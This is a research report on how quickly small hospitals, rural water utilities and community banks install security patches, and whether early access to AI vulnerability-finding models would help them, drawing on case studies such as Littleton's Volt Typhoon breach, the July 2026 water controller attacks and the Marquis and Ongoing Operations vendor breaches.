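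Suppose a device maker gets 30 days of early access to an AI model and finds a dangerous flaw in its device on day 5. It could follow the guidance exactly by warning hospitals on day 35 and sending out the patch on day 65, more than a month after the model's public release.

These duties apply only to the maker, and a hospital that receives a patch still has to get it installed. The health department's cybersecurity goals for hospitals include timely patching, but *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from the department's preparedness office, ASPR, describes the goals as voluntary.

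### How long repairs take

*Healthcare Industry Takes 8 Months to Resolve Half of Serious Vulnerabilities* (2025) draws on ten years of penetration tests by Cobalt, a company that sells them. In these tests, hired testers attack a customer's systems and report the weaknesses they find. Healthcare customers resolved only 57.4% of serious findings. The median time to fix those they resolved was 58 days, but resolving half of all serious findings took 244 days, a measure the report calls the half-life.

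The median and the half-life can both be true because this median, like Verizon's, leaves out unresolved findings. Imagine 1,000 serious findings. Customers resolve 574 of them, and half of those, 287, within 58 days. They reach 500, half of the original thousand, on day 244. They resolve another 74 after that, and 426 stay open. So although the median is 58 days, customers had resolved fewer than 30% of the findings by then. (The example ignores findings that are too recent for customers to have had a fair chance to fix them.)

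Cobalt's next report, *State of Pentesting in the Healthcare Industry*, gives a half-life of 55 days and reports that customers resolved 86% of high-risk findings. Healthcare organizations are unlikely to have become four times as fast at fixing findings in a year. The newer report covers five years of tests instead of ten, and classes 9% of healthcare findings as high-risk, while the older one classed 13.3% as serious. Much of the difference may therefore come from which findings each report counted.

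Neither half-life is a good estimate for a small hospital. Organizations that buy penetration tests probably have more money and staff for security than a typical rural hospital. Some findings also involve problems other than missing patches, such as a weak password or a mistake in software that the hospital wrote itself.

Cobalt's 2025 report also included a survey of security staff at organizations with 500 to 10,000 employees. *Healthcare Resolves Less Than Two-Thirds of “Serious” Security Findings* (Sutherland, 2025) reports that 43% of healthcare organizations resolved critical findings within three days, 37% in four to seven days and 14% in eight to 14 days. In total, 94% did so within two weeks, but these figures are self-reported and cover the systems that matter most to each organization. If they are roughly accurate, larger healthcare organizations can fix what they consider urgent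 well within a month, and the long half-life comes mostly from less urgent findings.

### Small hospitals and large ones

Neither Cobalt nor HHS reports patching times by hospital size. HHS's smaller survey included only four small hospitals, so its finding that 50% of them used free or consumer email refers to two hospitals. The larger survey had 177 small respondents, but "small" meant owning one hospital, so these could include large urban hospitals. SecurityScorecard's half-life of about 11 to 12 months is the closest available estimate for the smallest hospitals, but it covers organizations with up to 100 employees in any sector.

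According to the HHS interviews, small rural hospitals find it especially hard to hire security staff. Many hospitals don't allow remote work, so they have to recruit locally, and qualified applicants tend to choose industries that pay more. Some rural hospitals also kept treating patients with old devices that worked well but couldn't meet newer security standards, because they couldn't afford replacements.

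The few small hospitals that gave HHS figures spent between 0.69% and 0.80% of revenue on cybersecurity, a larger share than most bigger hospitals did. But at 0.75%, a hospital with $30 million in revenue has $225,000 a year for security staff, software and outside help combined. That might pay for one specialist and some tools, but not for anyone to cover when the specialist is away. Project Lifeline 250, a federal pilot, has begun offering rural hospitals free outside help on a small scale (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*).

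### Harm to patients when systems fail

Most evidence on the harm from outages comes from ransomware, in which attackers lock an organization's computers and demand payment. Better patching would prevent only some of these attacks, because many begin with a stolen password or a deceptive email.

*When all computers shut down* describes an attack that disabled every computer system at a general teaching hospital. Surgery, emergency visits and bed occupancy dropped sharply in the first week, and activity began to recover in the second. Births, heart catheterizations and outpatient visits did not fall. Activity rose 30% when the records and laboratory systems returned, and 50% when the imaging archive returned. A hospital may also hesitate to take these systems offline for a patch.

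The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital activity in England that week with a baseline. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day. Total activity across the health service did not change significantly, perhaps because other hospitals took some of the patients.

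Such patients can overload the hospitals that take them. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines two city emergency departments while a neighbouring health system was under attack for a month. Visits to the two departments rose from 6,114 in the period before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. Ambulance arrivals and waiting times also rose, and more patients left without seeing a doctor.

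Among people whose hearts stopped outside a hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near one that was under cyberattack, according to a study summarized in the review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. One such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so the number of patients was probably small and the size of the fall is very uncertain.

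Because of these effects on neighbours, attacks on a few hospitals can affect many communities. The yearly number of ransomware attacks on US healthcare organizations more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. Nearly 75% of the attacks on hospitals affected patient care.

An attack on a 25-bed hospital would divert far fewer patients than the one Dameff and colleagues studied, so crowding at other hospitals would probably be milder. But the next emergency department may be an hour's drive away, and for a patient with a stroke or heart attack, that drive could do more harm than a crowded waiting room.

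### What a hospital could patch within 30 days

The times in the table start on the day each product's maker publishes the patch. The judgments in the last column assume that someone at the hospital has time set aside for the work.

| System | Who installs the patch | What stops during the work | Patched within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers | IT staff, or the computer automatically | One computer, for minutes | Yes, mostly |
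| Records system that its maker hosts | The maker | Sometimes access to records | Probably |
| Records system on the hospital's own server | IT staff, once the maker confirms the patch works | Access to records | Yes, with a monthly maintenance night |
| Network equipment | IT staff or a contractor | Everything that uses the network | Possible, but often takes much longer |
| Medical devices with support | Technicians or the manufacturer | The device | Some of them |
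| Medical devices without support | Nobody | Not applicable | No |

If the 30 days start when a software maker first gets a new AI model, the hospital can patch far fewer systems in time. For example, if the maker publishes a patch on day 20, the hospital has ten days left to install it. That is enough for most office computers, and for a hosted records system if the host installs the patch quickly, but a monthly maintenance night would usually come too late.

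Few medical device patches would exist by then, but a warning could still be useful. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer has no patch ready, so it tells hospitals within 30 days to disconnect the device from their networks and sends the patch within 60 days. A small hospital could disconnect an infusion pump that nurses can program by hand. Disconnecting a bedside monitor that sends alarms to the nurses' station would be much harder, because someone would have to stay near the patient to hear them.

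## Small water utilities

A small water utility has far fewer computers than a hospital, and its staff may not think of the most important ones as computers. A town of 1,500 people might have one well, a small treatment building and a water tower two miles away, all run by one certified operator. An outside firm, known as an integrator, would have designed, programmed and installed the system's controls.

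### Controllers, screens and modems

The well pump has a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment on and off. A second controller measures the water level in the tower. The first controller starts the pump when the level drops below a set point and stops it when the tower is full.

The operator watches levels and pressures on a screen and can start or stop the pump from there. If the screen loses contact with a controller, the controller may keep running its program, but the operator can't see what it is doing and may have to drive to the site.

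No cable runs to the tower, so its controller sends readings through a cellular modem. The integrator may use the same modem to check or reprogram the controller without traveling to the town. In a safe setup, a gateway checks the identity of anyone trying to connect. A simpler setup gives the modem a public internet address, so anyone on the internet can reach the controller.

The utility also has an office network for email and billing, with ordinary computers and a firewall that staff can patch much as a hospital would. The controllers should be on a separate network, but a utility without a network engineer may well have them on the same one.

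### Why utilities rarely patch controllers

People need water all day, but a utility can stop a pump for a while if its tower holds enough water. If the imaginary town uses 150,000 gallons a day and its tower holds that much, the operator could fill the tower, stop the pump for an hour and update the controller. The greater danger is that the controller doesn't restart properly or loses its program. The operator would then have to switch the pump by hand, day and night, until the integrator arrived. A large utility can try the update on a spare controller first, but a small one may not have a spare.

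The integrator often has the programming software and the only good copy of the program, so the utility has to wait for a visit. Suppose an integrator looks after 40 small utilities and can update two a day. The last utility gets its patch after 20 working days, or four weeks, even if the integrator starts on the day of publication and does nothing else. Updating over the internet would be quicker, but it requires the kind of remote connection that attackers look for.

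Official advice also allows for delay. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA and other agencies, 2026) recommends installing controller patches during established downtime, although flaws in the KEV catalog may need faster action. A utility that schedules downtime once a year can follow this advice and still take nearly 12 months to install a patch.

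Much of the hardware is old. Industrial equipment can stay in service for decades and may not support modern security features, according to an American University article on attacks on water systems. Rockwell Automation, a large maker of controllers, discontinued its MicroLogix 1100 in April 2022 and isn't expected to release more patches for it. The device still works, so a utility has little reason to replace it except security.

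Some flaws have no patch even on newer controllers. One such flaw, in Rockwell's Logix controllers, became public in February 2021. The controllers use a secret key to recognize Rockwell's programming software, and an attacker who obtains the key can pose as the software and reprogram them. According to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026), Rockwell said that a patch could not fully fix the flaw and advised compensating controls instead. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog in March 2026, after attackers had used it. Faster patching could not have helped, because there was no patch to install, although Tenable attributes the five-year gap to the persistent difficulty of patching OT.

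### What inspections and scans have found

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned in 2024 that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected were violating a 2018 law on risk assessments and emergency plans. Tenable repeats this as a share of all US water systems, but the EPA's figure covers only those it inspected. The figure also measures compliance with paperwork requirements, which doesn't show whether a utility has patched its software.

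The same year, the EPA's inspector general scanned about 1,000 drinking water systems from outside their networks and found critical or high-risk flaws at 97 of them. The scanned systems served 193 million people in total, or about 190,000 each on average, so the result describes large utilities. Small ones could be safer because they have less equipment on the internet, or less safe because nobody maintains it. A single scan also can't show how long a flaw has been open.

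None of the large scanning studies reports how long water systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, the great majority of community water systems, take to patch. The repair times from CISA's free scanning service are for all sectors combined. SecurityScorecard's half-life of 11 to 12 months for small organizations is again the nearest substitute, but it is weak evidence of how quickly utilities patch controllers.

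There is a little direct evidence on controllers. On August 3, 2026, the security company Forescout (2026) used a public search engine for internet-connected devices to look for Rockwell controllers. It found 4,407 that anyone could reach, including 2,844 in the United States. Over 70% of the American ones were on cellular networks. Factories and other businesses use the same controllers, so only some of these belong to water utilities.

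Forescout looked more closely at 22 devices in cities where attackers had recently disrupted water systems. Their firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) indicated that 19 had a flaw first catalogued in 2017. This suggests that patches were delayed by many years, but the 19 may reflect the habits of only a few utilities, if the devices belonged to water utilities at all. Fifteen of the 22 were in one city and had similar serial numbers and firmware, so they probably had a single owner.

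Utilities have also been slow to take controllers off the internet. The number of exposed Rockwell controllers worldwide fell by 47% between March 2020 and June 2026, from 7,814 to 4,169. That decline took more than six years, while the slowest half-life in the scanning studies, Bitsight's 621 days for flaws outside the KEV catalog, is under two years. The comparison is rough because owners were also connecting new controllers during those years. But Rockwell had told its customers several times since 2018 not to put controllers directly on the internet, and owners can disconnect one without waiting for a patch.

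Evidence on staff and budgets is mostly descriptive. Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that many utilities lack the money, staff and technical capacity to use security tools. Low revenue may explain this. A utility with 300 customers who each pay $50 a month takes in $180,000 a year, which has to cover the operator's wages, chemicals, electricity, repairs and laboratory tests before any security work.

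### An unpatched firewall in Littleton

Littleton, Massachusetts, has about 10,000 residents, and one municipal department supplies their electricity and water. On a Friday in November 2023, the FBI called Nick Lawler, the department's general manager, to say that Chinese hackers were in its network. Lawler thought the call was a scam until federal agents came to the office on Monday. The department was one of about 200 victims of a campaign known as Volt Typhoon.

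The hackers had been inside the utility's systems since February, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*. CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing* reports that they got in through a weakness in a firewall, stole login details and then posed as employees. They didn't install malicious software, which security tools might have noticed.

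An outside firm seems to have left the firewall unpatched. The American Public Power Association, which represents municipal utilities, lists a firewall patch that a managed security provider "had not completed" among the department's main weaknesses at the time. The association doesn't explicitly connect that patch to the break-in, but MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, a summary of a magazine article, reports that the hackers used a year-old firewall flaw, which is consistent with a missed patch.

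Lawler himself, however, calls the flaw a zero-day in Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*, adding that he had never heard the term before. The accounts may be compatible if hackers first used the flaw elsewhere, before a patch existed, and reached Littleton after the patch was available, which would make it an n-day for Littleton. This seems the most likely explanation, though none of the accounts identifies the flaw or dates the patch.

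If so, the first four steps from discovery to patch had already happened, and the outside firm failed at the fifth. Discovering the flaw earlier would have helped only if the firm had also installed the patch earlier. Lawler had paid the firm to do this work, but a small utility may have no way to check whether its provider has done it. Installing the patch as late as June would not have helped, because the hackers already had employees' passwords by then and no longer needed the flaw.

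The hackers never gained control of the water system, but they took data on operating procedures and the layout of the electricity grid. It is doubtful that the separation between the office network and the controllers kept them out, as MITRE's summary claims. The American Public Power Association reports that anyone with administrator credentials could reach the entire network, and Dragos, the security company that helped remove the hackers, lists mixed office and OT traffic among the department's earlier problems. Dragos also found signs of the hackers close to the controllers. US officials believe Volt Typhoon wanted access ready for a future conflict, so the hackers may not have tried to take control yet.

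Afterwards, the department spent more than $50,000 rebuilding its network, with help from CISA. For the utility with 300 customers, that would be more than a quarter of its annual revenue.

Other small utilities face the same kind of attack. Volt Typhoon typically gets in through flaws in firewalls and remote-access equipment, and CISA, NSA and FBI's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* confirms that the group's victims include small organizations with limited security. Manufacturers usually still publish patches for this equipment, so finding flaws early and installing patches promptly can both help.

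### The attacks of July 2026

The attacks on American water systems in July 2026 began on the 26th and 27th and disrupted utilities in more than 30 Minnesota communities. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, attackers disabled the controls of the well and treatment plant, and workers took about two hours to restore them. The city of Plymouth disconnected equipment at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, and crews ran it by hand. In Georgia, a utility told its 300,000 customers to boil their water because of a drop in pressure.

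The FBI knew of incidents in seven states by July 30, and news organizations counted at least 12 by early August. CISA (2026) warned that attackers were targeting water organizations of all sizes.

CISA reported malicious activity targeting more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Later reports often refer to this as breaches of more than 100 utilities, but attackers don't succeed against everything they target, and one utility can have several exposed systems. The number of utilities breached could therefore be lower than 100, or higher if some never noticed or reported an attack.

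The attackers reached MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers over the internet, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). They then made two changes:

1. They gave the controller a new network address. The operator's screen kept looking for it at the old address and lost contact.
2. They turned on the controller's password protection and chose a password. The utility's staff could then no longer connect to the controller to undo the first change.

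Neither change requires a software flaw. Rockwell Automation reported that the attackers set passwords on controllers that previously had none, so they didn't have to guess a default password. Paganini (2026) notes in *CISA Warns Water Utilities* that many of the controllers were connected directly to a cellular modem, with no firewall or gateway in between.

Forescout found no confirmation that the attackers used any catalogued flaw, and concluded that they could have caused the known effects without one. The Logix flaw that CISA listed in March doesn't affect MicroLogix controllers. Rockwell Automation (2026) updated its security notice in September to cover two more product lines. The notice offers a workaround but no fix.

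The evidence is incomplete. At least one organization found altered programs on controllers at several sites, which goes beyond changing addresses and passwords. Many exposed controllers also had old flaws that attackers could have used. The attackers had an easier way in, but an investigation may yet find that they used those flaws at some utilities.

The FBI and EPA also noticed that third parties had set up similar networks for several victims. If an integrator uses the same unsafe design for 40 customers, attackers have 40 targets with the same weaknesses.

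Iran's responsibility for the attacks has not been firmly established. CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* considers Iran the likely culprit but notes that the US government had not confirmed this. By September, the government had tentatively attributed the attacks to Iran, according to News From The States' *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for New Hampshire's water suppliers* (2026).

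### Risk that no patch removes

CyberAv3ngers had attacked water controllers before, and there too a patch would have done little.

| Attack | Way in | Could a patch have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Littleton, 2023 | Flaw in a firewall | Probably, if installed in time |
| At least 75 Unitronics controllers, from late 2023 | Default passwords on exposed devices | No |
| Controllers in several sectors, from March 2026 | Exposed, badly configured devices, and probably the Logix flaw | No, because the Logix flaw has no full patch |
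| Water utilities, July 2026 | Exposed devices, many without passwords | No, as far as is known |

In the campaign that began in March 2026, attackers used such access at one victim to load a program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The program also disabled shutdown and alarm systems, so the equipment could have become unsafe without alerting the operators.

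Giving the makers of water equipment an AI model 90 days before the July attacks, or earlier, would have made no difference. Even if the makers had found and patched every flaw in their products, and every utility had installed the patches the day they were published, the attackers could still have connected to a controller without a password and changed its address.

The table can't show what share of the sector's risk is of this kind. People notice when a pump stops, but the hackers in Littleton went unnoticed for about nine months, until the FBI called the department. Quiet break-ins through unpatched firewalls are probably undercounted, so patching may matter more than the table suggests.

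AI models could also help with some problems that aren't software flaws. A device maker could use one to redesign its default settings, for example so that a controller won't accept remote changes until its owner sets a password. The FBI, CISA, NSA and other agencies urge manufacturers to make their default settings safer. But new defaults mostly protect new devices, and an old controller would get them only if someone installed an update.

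A model could also search for a utility's exposed devices, though Forescout did this with an ordinary search engine. Finding out who is responsible for the devices is harder. Someone may have to go to the pumping station to look for cellular modems, since CISA warns that operators, vendors or integrators may have installed them without documentation and that routine scans can miss them.

Holding back a model might also slow attackers in ways unrelated to patching. According to Tenable, OpenAI disclosed in October 2024 that CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT to research targets and debug code. A better model could speed up this work, but the July attacks needed little of this work, and attackers can already use earlier models for it.

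New AI models may still make software flaws a bigger part of the water sector's risk. *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), an April bulletin from WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing centre, warned that AI could make old utility software more attractive to attackers and urgent patches more frequent. If a flaw were found early in a discontinued controller such as the MicroLogix 1100, utilities would probably get a warning but no patch.

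Taking controllers off the public internet, the main advice from CISA and the FBI, would have blocked the July attacks. But a utility that still needs remote access then has to put a gateway or firewall in front of the controllers, and someone has to keep that equipment patched. Hackers entered Littleton through the same type of equipment.

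## Community banks

A community bank has less equipment of its own to patch than a hospital because other companies run much of its technology. When a teller records a deposit, for example, the entry usually goes into software that a core provider maintains. How soon a patch protects the bank therefore depends largely on its suppliers.

### Who installs the patch

Core software records every deposit, withdrawal and loan payment, calculates interest, and supplies the balances that customers see online. Many banks pay the core provider to host it. The provider then installs each patch on its own servers, which protects all the banks that use them. Other banks run the software on a server in their own building and have to install each patch themselves after the provider publishes it.

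An outside firm often manages the bank's network as well. The bank's own staff typically look after the branch computers and some of the firewalls, and check on suppliers.

| System | Who installs a patch | What the bank can do if it is late |
|---|---|---|
| Core software that the provider hosts | The core provider | Complain, or enforce the contract |
| Core software on the bank's own server | Bank staff or an IT firm | Install it sooner |
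| Network that an outside firm manages | That firm | Ask for proof of patching |
| Branch computers and the bank's own firewalls | Bank staff, or the computer automatically | Set aside more staff time |
| Other suppliers' systems that hold customer data | Each supplier | Complain, or stop sending data |

A contract can set a deadline for patches and let the bank inspect the supplier's security, but a small bank has little power to insist on either. *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations* (Revell, 2026), an opinion article, describes community banks as reliant on, and constrained by, a handful of core vendors. CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, complains that core providers are often more interested in cross-selling.

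*New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) cites a survey in which only 58% of community and midsize banks had the right to audit their IT provider. Many banks couldn't say what software that provider runs. When a software maker publishes a notice about a flaw, these banks don't know whether it affects them until the provider tells them.

### What regulators check

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and federal savings associations. In September 2025 these included 961 banks, 695 of them with less than $1 billion in assets, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). The Federal Reserve and the FDIC supervise most other community banks, together with the states.

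Guidelines shared by all three agencies require a bank to have a security program that protects customer information against anticipated threats. The OCC describes these duties in general terms and does not specify how many days a bank has to install a patch. Its examiners judge whether a bank manages patching well for its size and the risks it takes.

Bank regulators fully examine each bank every 12 to 18 months, including its IT and cybersecurity. At simpler community banks, general bank examiners with some IT training can do the IT and cybersecurity part. If a bank on an 18-month cycle installs one critical patch 60 days late, the chance that an examination starts during those 60 days is about one in nine. Examiners can still discover the delay afterwards, but only if the bank or its IT firm has kept records.

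The agencies also examine some suppliers directly, usually in joint examinations. They choose suppliers partly by how critical the services are and how many banks use them, and they typically look at core processing, payments and similar services. They are therefore likely to examine a large core provider, and much less likely to examine a local IT firm with ten bank clients. Client banks can read the resulting reports, which partly makes up for any lack of a right to audit the supplier.

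Regulators have stricter rules about reporting an attack. A bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. A supplier must tell each affected bank as soon as possible if an incident has materially disrupted its services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. Neither duty applies to a flaw that nobody has used yet, so a supplier could leave a device unpatched for months without having to tell its client banks under this rule.

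### Evidence on delay

The OCC says its supervision has found concerns about patch management, old, unsupported systems, and how banks organize their systems and data. It doesn't say how many banks had these problems or how large those banks were, so the findings confirm that late patching happens but can't show whether small banks patch more slowly than big ones.

SecurityScorecard's half-lives are for finance as a whole (426 days) or for organizations with 11 to 100 employees in any sector (334 days). A letter to the Treasury secretary published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites a Federal Reserve study of cyber vulnerabilities at large institutions and their suppliers. None of this evidence is specific to community banks, and a core provider's cloud server may be patched on a very different schedule from a branch's firewall.

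Surveys of bankers mostly measure how worried they are. Community bankers again ranked cybersecurity as their top concern in the state supervisors' 2025 survey, followed by technology and its costs, according to Banking Dive.

Credit unions are a useful comparison because they offer many of the same services as community banks, and many are small. They are owned by their members. Their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, received reports of 588 cyber incidents in the year to April 2026, according to its *Cybersecurity and Credit Union System Resilience Report* (2026). The total includes deceptive emails, attacks that make cash machines pay out, and incidents at suppliers, so it isn't a count of missed patches. More than 300 credit unions, a small minority, used CISA's free scanning.

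Two attacks on suppliers show in more detail the harm that late patching can cause, although investigators and the companies involved have not publicly settled the cause of either attack.

### Ongoing Operations, 2023

On November 26, 2023, ransomware attackers struck Ongoing Operations, which provided cloud services to credit unions and belonged to Trellance, a credit union technology company. About 60 credit unions lost services.

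Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, blamed the attack on a flaw in NetScaler, a product that manages network traffic and remote access. NetScaler's owner had warned customers about the flaw, later known as Citrix Bleed, on October 10, according to American Banker's *Citrix software bug leads to outages at 60 credit unions*. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, reported that a patch came out in early October. If Beaumont was right, the patch had been available for about 47 days when the attackers struck.

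It is less clear whose device lacked the patch. American Banker and ACA International both took Beaumont to mean equipment at Ongoing Operations. But according to the passage quoted in CU Times' *Days Into Ransomware Attack, Many CUs Remain ‘Non-Operational’* (2023), the platform that had gone without NetScaler patches since May belonged to FedComp, another Trellance company, and the attackers got in through Ongoing Operations. Ongoing Operations had not confirmed the cause when ACA International wrote about the attack.

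An unpatched device somewhere in the group is still the most likely explanation. Cybersecurity Dive also considered the link to Citrix Bleed apparent, though it too relied on Beaumont. A 47-day delay would not have been unusual, since Verizon's 2025 median for organizations that fully fixed a flaw was 43 days. Installing no patches from May to November would have been much worse, and would suggest neglected maintenance rather than a slow response to one warning.

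Ongoing Operations told several credit unions about the ransomware, which then told the NCUA, according to The Record's *60 credit unions facing outages due to ransomware attack*. Finextra's *Ransomware attack on vendor causes outages at 60 credit unions* quotes a company statement dated December 2, six days after the attack. A rule approved that February already required credit unions to report a significant incident to the NCUA within 72 hours. The rule could speed up the response to an attack, but credit unions had no similar way to learn about the missing patch beforehand.

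On December 4, many of the credit unions were still not operating normally. One, NY Bravest, built its own database so that staff could tell members their balances. All were fully operational as of December 12, according to The Record, so some disruption may have lasted up to 16 days. Patching all of its own computers would not have protected a credit union from the outage.

The NCUA also had less power over the supplier than bank regulators would have had, because it lacked their authority to examine outside service providers. Its *Cybersecurity & Credit Union Resilience Report* (NCUA, 2023), published before the attack, called this a growing "regulatory blindspot" and noted that several oversight bodies had asked Congress to close it.

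### Marquis, 2025

Marquis Software Solutions, a Texas company that served more than 700 banks and credit unions, detected a ransomware attack on August 14, 2025. The attackers copied the names, Social Security numbers and account information of its clients' customers. Early filings with state attorneys general covered more than 400,000 people at 74 institutions, according to SC Media's *Ransomware attack on Marquis Software Solutions targeted 74 banks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Marquis Software Breach Affects Over 780,000 Nationwide* later reported a total of more than 780,000.

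Early reports blamed a flaw in a SonicWall firewall. TechRadar's *Over 70 US banks and credit unions affected by Marquis ransomware breach* suggested a possible link to CVE-2024-40766. The 2024 in that identifier is a year, so a patch was probably available well before August 2025. If this flaw was the cause, Marquis might have prevented the attack by patching its firewall.

Marquis later gave a different explanation, saying the attackers had obtained login details from a backup of its firewall settings stored in SonicWall's cloud (Apostol, 2026, *Marquis Data Breach Linked to SonicWall Hack*). SonicWall denied a direct connection, according to TechRadar's *Marquis confirms data breach, point finger of blame at SonicWall firewall*. Both companies have money at stake because Marquis wants SonicWall to pay for the damage.

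The later account deserves more weight than the first guesses because it rests on an outside investigation, whose results Marquis reported, but it isn't conclusive. If it is correct, a fully patched firewall would not have kept the attackers out. Marquis could have changed its passwords, but the theft from SonicWall came to light only a month after the attack on Marquis, according to SC Media's *Marquis Software Solutions breach pinned on SonicWall hack*. SonicWall first said that fewer than 5% of customers were affected, and revised that figure in October.

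American Banker's *VPN vulnerability leads to data breaches at 70 banks* warned that patching the SonicWall flaw wasn't enough, because attackers were logging in with stolen credentials. Administrators also had to reset passwords, and a scanner that looks for missing patches would not show whether they had.

Marquis finished reviewing the copied files in late October, about ten weeks after the attack. Until then, it probably couldn't have given a bank a complete list of affected customers. The federal rule on suppliers may not help much in such a case, because it requires a supplier to notify banks only when its services are disrupted, and thieves can copy data without disrupting anything. Marquis did reportedly shut down some systems, which may have been disruptive enough for the rule to apply.

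### Access and advice in 2026

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the first 40 companies to receive Anthropic's Mythos model, according to S&P Global. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the largest banks together to discuss it.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, praised that meeting in a speech on April 27. She said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026) that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to Mythos. She promised that regulators would keep banks informed about the risks, but did not announce a way for small banks to use the model.

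In May, the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks so that the banks could strengthen their systems, according to unnamed sources in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026).

Regulators' advice to banks in general was more conventional. The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026) recommends timely patching and logins that require more than a password to protect against attackers who use AI. The OCC also said it was reviewing its rules so that AI would be available to all the banks it supervises, "rather than only a few". It was referring to AI in banking generally, and did not promise early access to restricted models. In a May letter that Deloitte quotes, New York's financial regulator told firms that the best preparation for the new models was "a robust cybersecurity program".

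None of this gave small banks a new deadline. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that US regulators had still set no formal expectations in response to the new models when the European Central Bank told the banks it supervises to fix flaws faster.

ICBA pressed for access while trying to limit new obligations. By mid-April, it had contacted the Treasury and the White House, and set up a task force and advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states. In May, it joined associations from energy, healthcare and other sectors in asking for coordinated federal action (*Leading American Trade Associations Urge Federal Action to Address AI-Enabled Cyber Risk*, ICBA, 2026). The next day, it asked a council of financial regulators to avoid undue burdens on smaller institutions (*Recommendations for Responsible AI Adoption*, ICBA, 2026). After the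 June executive order named community banks, ICBA said it hoped for equitable access to federal AI security resources.

Some community bankers want more regulation if it addresses the risk from vendors. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that executives called for regulatory standards because of their growing reliance on outside technology. Some years earlier, according to ABA Banking Journal, Bowman suggested that regulators could use their existing powers to move some of the burden from community banks to their service providers.

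There is a good practical case for this, because examiners can look closely at a handful of core providers more easily than at thousands of banks, and the provider is the one that can install the patch. The main objection is that a bank may stop checking a supplier once it believes the government is doing so. Providers could also pass the cost on to client banks, though those banks already pay for their own separate checks.

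Regulators had not settled the question by late 2026. In April, Bowman said they were rewriting their guidance on managing suppliers, which she called vague. She later said, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*, that bank boards and managers should actively prevent cyber incidents, but that oversight should depend on a bank's size and complexity. In November, regulators extended the public comment period on supplier guidance by a month, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

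### Reaching hundreds of banks through one supplier

A core provider that hosts its own software both makes and runs it, so if it had a tested patch on day 20 of a 30-day pre-release window, it could install the patch that night. Every bank on those servers would be protected ten days before the model's release, without doing anything. A bank that runs the same software in its own building would have those ten days to install the patch itself.

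Central patching can be an advantage even when the provider is slow. If 500 banks each patched their own server at a steady rate, with SecurityScorecard's half-life of 334 days, only about 46 would have installed a given patch after 47 days. A provider that installed it on day 47 would protect the other 454 sooner than they would have protected themselves. The half-life isn't specific to banks, but the provider would still protect most of them sooner if they patched several times faster.

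The disadvantage of shared hosting is that one break-in can reach all 500 banks. If each bank runs its own server and has a 1% chance of a break-in, five banks will suffer one on average. If one provider hosts them all, a 1% chance of a break-in there gives the same average, but all 500 banks would be hit at once. They would then compete for the same few people who could restore their systems. Attackers also have more reason to spend time on the provider than on any single bank, so hosting reduces the average harm only if the provider's defences more than make up for this.

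Early access would therefore help most at a supplier that many banks share and that writes the software it runs. Neither Ongoing Operations nor Marquis fits this description well. The reported weak points were in products from NetScaler's owner and SonicWall, so both suppliers depended on another company, much as a bank does. Dortch's guide for community banks calls the danger from a supplier's own suppliers "fourth-party risk".

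The patch for the flaw at Ongoing Operations probably already existed, so finding the flaw again with a better model would not have helped. A model might have helped by checking the company's network for devices that still lacked the patch, if someone had then installed it. In the Marquis attack, early access to a model might have helped SonicWall more than Marquis, if the attackers really used the stolen backup and a model could have found the weakness that exposed it.

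Access for core providers also wouldn't cover the firewalls and computers in a bank's branches. The bank's own staff or its network firm has to patch those, and there are far more network firms than core providers.

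## How soon attackers exploit a flaw, and whom they target

Patching late does harm only if an attacker exploits the flaw first. If Beaumont was right about Ongoing Operations, attackers struck about 47 days after the patch came out. Many other organizations leave patches uninstalled for much longer without being attacked, partly because attackers use very few of the flaws available to them.

### From publication to the first attack

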